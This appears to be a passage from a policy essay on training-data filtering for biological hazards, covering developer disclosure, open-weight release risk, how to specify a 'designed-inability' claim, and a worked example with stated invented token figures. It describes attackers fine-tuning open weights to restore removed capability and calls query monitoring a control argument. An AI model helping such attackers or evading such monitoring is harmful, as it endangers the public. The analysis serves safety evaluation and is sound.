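On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in similarly general terms. The mix includes synthetic data from other models, and the company used "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including removing duplicates. Anthropic did publish a research experiment by Chen and colleagues on filtering weapons information, but it does not describe a product. According to Jerry Wei's later account, the company decided against relying on such filtering, which may explain why it reports so little about it.

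Moonshot AI gave outsiders more information when it named the subject it had filtered for Kimi K3.1 Pro and published scores with and without the restrictions. Those scores are the right kind of figures to publish, but outsiders still need to verify them.

Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, interviewed Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*. Biderman said that large companies could filter data this way, "and who knows if they do it". She blamed their secrecy on competition and concern about copyright. Developers also have a legitimate reason to withhold the removed documents or a detailed blocklist, because either could help an attacker. That reason doesn't apply to the share of text removed, the stages the filter covered or the scores of a matched unfiltered model.

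### Weights that stay in circulation

A developer can withdraw a closed model when its successor is ready, but OpenAI acknowledged that it could not add protections to gpt-oss or revoke access to it after release. The smaller version runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, so many people can keep a working copy.

The weights in those copies stay the same, but attackers get better at using them as researchers publish better fine-tuning methods and others build better search tools and scaffolding. Cheaper chips will probably matter little, because the computing for such attacks already costs little. AI assistants that help an attacker choose papers and check the retrained model's answers could matter much more, since expertise is the larger obstacle.

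Unfiltered open models also improve. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put open-weight models six to twelve months behind closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated the gap at about four months. If that gap also applies to dangerous capabilities, a capability that first appears in a closed model could be available in an open one about four months later. An attacker could then use that open model, even if the filtered model still lacked the capability.

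When OpenAI released gpt-oss, other open models were already available, and on most of Wallace and colleagues' biology tests one of them scored at or near the level gpt-oss reached before they fine-tuned it. This reduces both the harm from the release and the value of the filter. A developer that cites filtering as a reason to publish weights should therefore estimate how soon comparable unfiltered models will be available.

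### What a designed-inability claim should specify

A claim that a model "doesn't know virology" is too broad to test. The developer should define the domain precisely enough for specialists to sort documents by it, and list the adjacent knowledge that stayed in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues warn that such boundaries usually leave gray areas that people can exploit. Their own experiment avoided this by using an existing benchmark, WMDP-Bio, as the target.

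With the claim, the developer should also report what the model can still do in the forget domain, and compare that with both a fixed danger threshold and an unfiltered model. The developer should test the model with written reasoning allowed, and again after harmless fine-tuning, which can restore some ability.

The attacker's budget needs to cover text, computing and expertise, as it did in Wallace and colleagues' tests of gpt-oss. Even a generous budget leaves some uncertainty, because tests like those of O'Brien and colleagues give, as they point out, only a lower bound on what the worst attack could achieve. The claim should therefore name the attacks that the developer tried.

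A claim that a model is unable to do something should specify its tools, because a model that doesn't know a fact can still look it up. The developer should say whether the model has access to search, private databases or laboratory equipment, and should test it with the tools that attackers could connect. For open-weight models, that means any publicly available tool.

To establish provenance, the developer has to account for everything used to train the weights, including synthetic text, the models that wrote it, any teacher used for distillation, user data and reinforcement-learning environments. The EU form already covers several of these sources. It would be far more useful for a safety case if developers also stated which version of the hazard filter they applied to each source.

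Finally, the claim should list the events that would void it, in addition to the usual triggers for retesting. These include further training on unfiltered data, a new tool, an attack that needs less than the assumed budget, and the discovery that the filter missed part of the subject. Theft of the weights would void any claim that depends on restricted access. The developer of a closed model can respond by restricting or withdrawing it, but the developer of an open model can only warn people, so the claim has to allow for such events before release.

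### A filtered model gets a larger successor

Suppose a company releases Model A, a closed model without search, and claims that the model lacks knowledge of how to make known viruses more transmissible. Before filtering, its training data contained 10 billion tokens on this subject. The filter missed 1% of them, so the model trained on 100 million. The figures in this example are invented.

The company then trains Model B, which is larger and can search the web. Its web data contains 40 billion tokens on the subject before filtering. The company also adds science text written by an older, unfiltered model, with 100 million tokens on the subject, and expert examples with another 20 million. It doesn't filter either addition. If $T_i$ is the number of relevant tokens in source $i$ and $m_i$ is the share that reaches the model, the total is

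$$E = \sum_i m_i T_i = (0.01 \times 40{,}000) + (1 \times 100) + (1 \times 20) = 520 \text{ million tokens}.$$

Model B trains on more than five times as much text about the subject as Model A, although the filter works equally well. Filtering the two additions would lower the total only to about 401 million. To get back to 100 million, the company would also have to cut the filter's miss rate from 1% to about 0.25%.

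| Premise | Model A | Model B | Does the premise survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Making known viruses more transmissible | The same | Yes |
| Danger threshold | 40% on a fixed test | Not yet reviewed | Only if specialists confirm it |
| Residual capability | 28% on that test | Unknown | No, the company must measure it |
| Attacker's access | Prompts only | Prompts only | Yes, while the weights stay secure |
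| Tools | None | Web search | No |
| Provenance | Filtered web text | Filtered web text and two unfiltered sources | No |

The threshold needs review because a model that reasons better may do more harm with the same facts. The residual score could rise or fall. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with scale, but the filtered models still improved. Model B also has more relevant text to learn from, so the company can't assume its score will stay near 28%.

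The company can repair part of the argument by filtering the two additions, retraining Model B and testing it without search. If the score stays below a confirmed threshold, the company can claim that Model B lacks the knowledge when it has no tools. The company still needs separate evidence that users can't get dangerous help through search, for example because it blocks certain sources and monitors queries. This is a control argument, and it fails if the company publishes the weights, because anyone could then connect the model to an unrestricted search engine.
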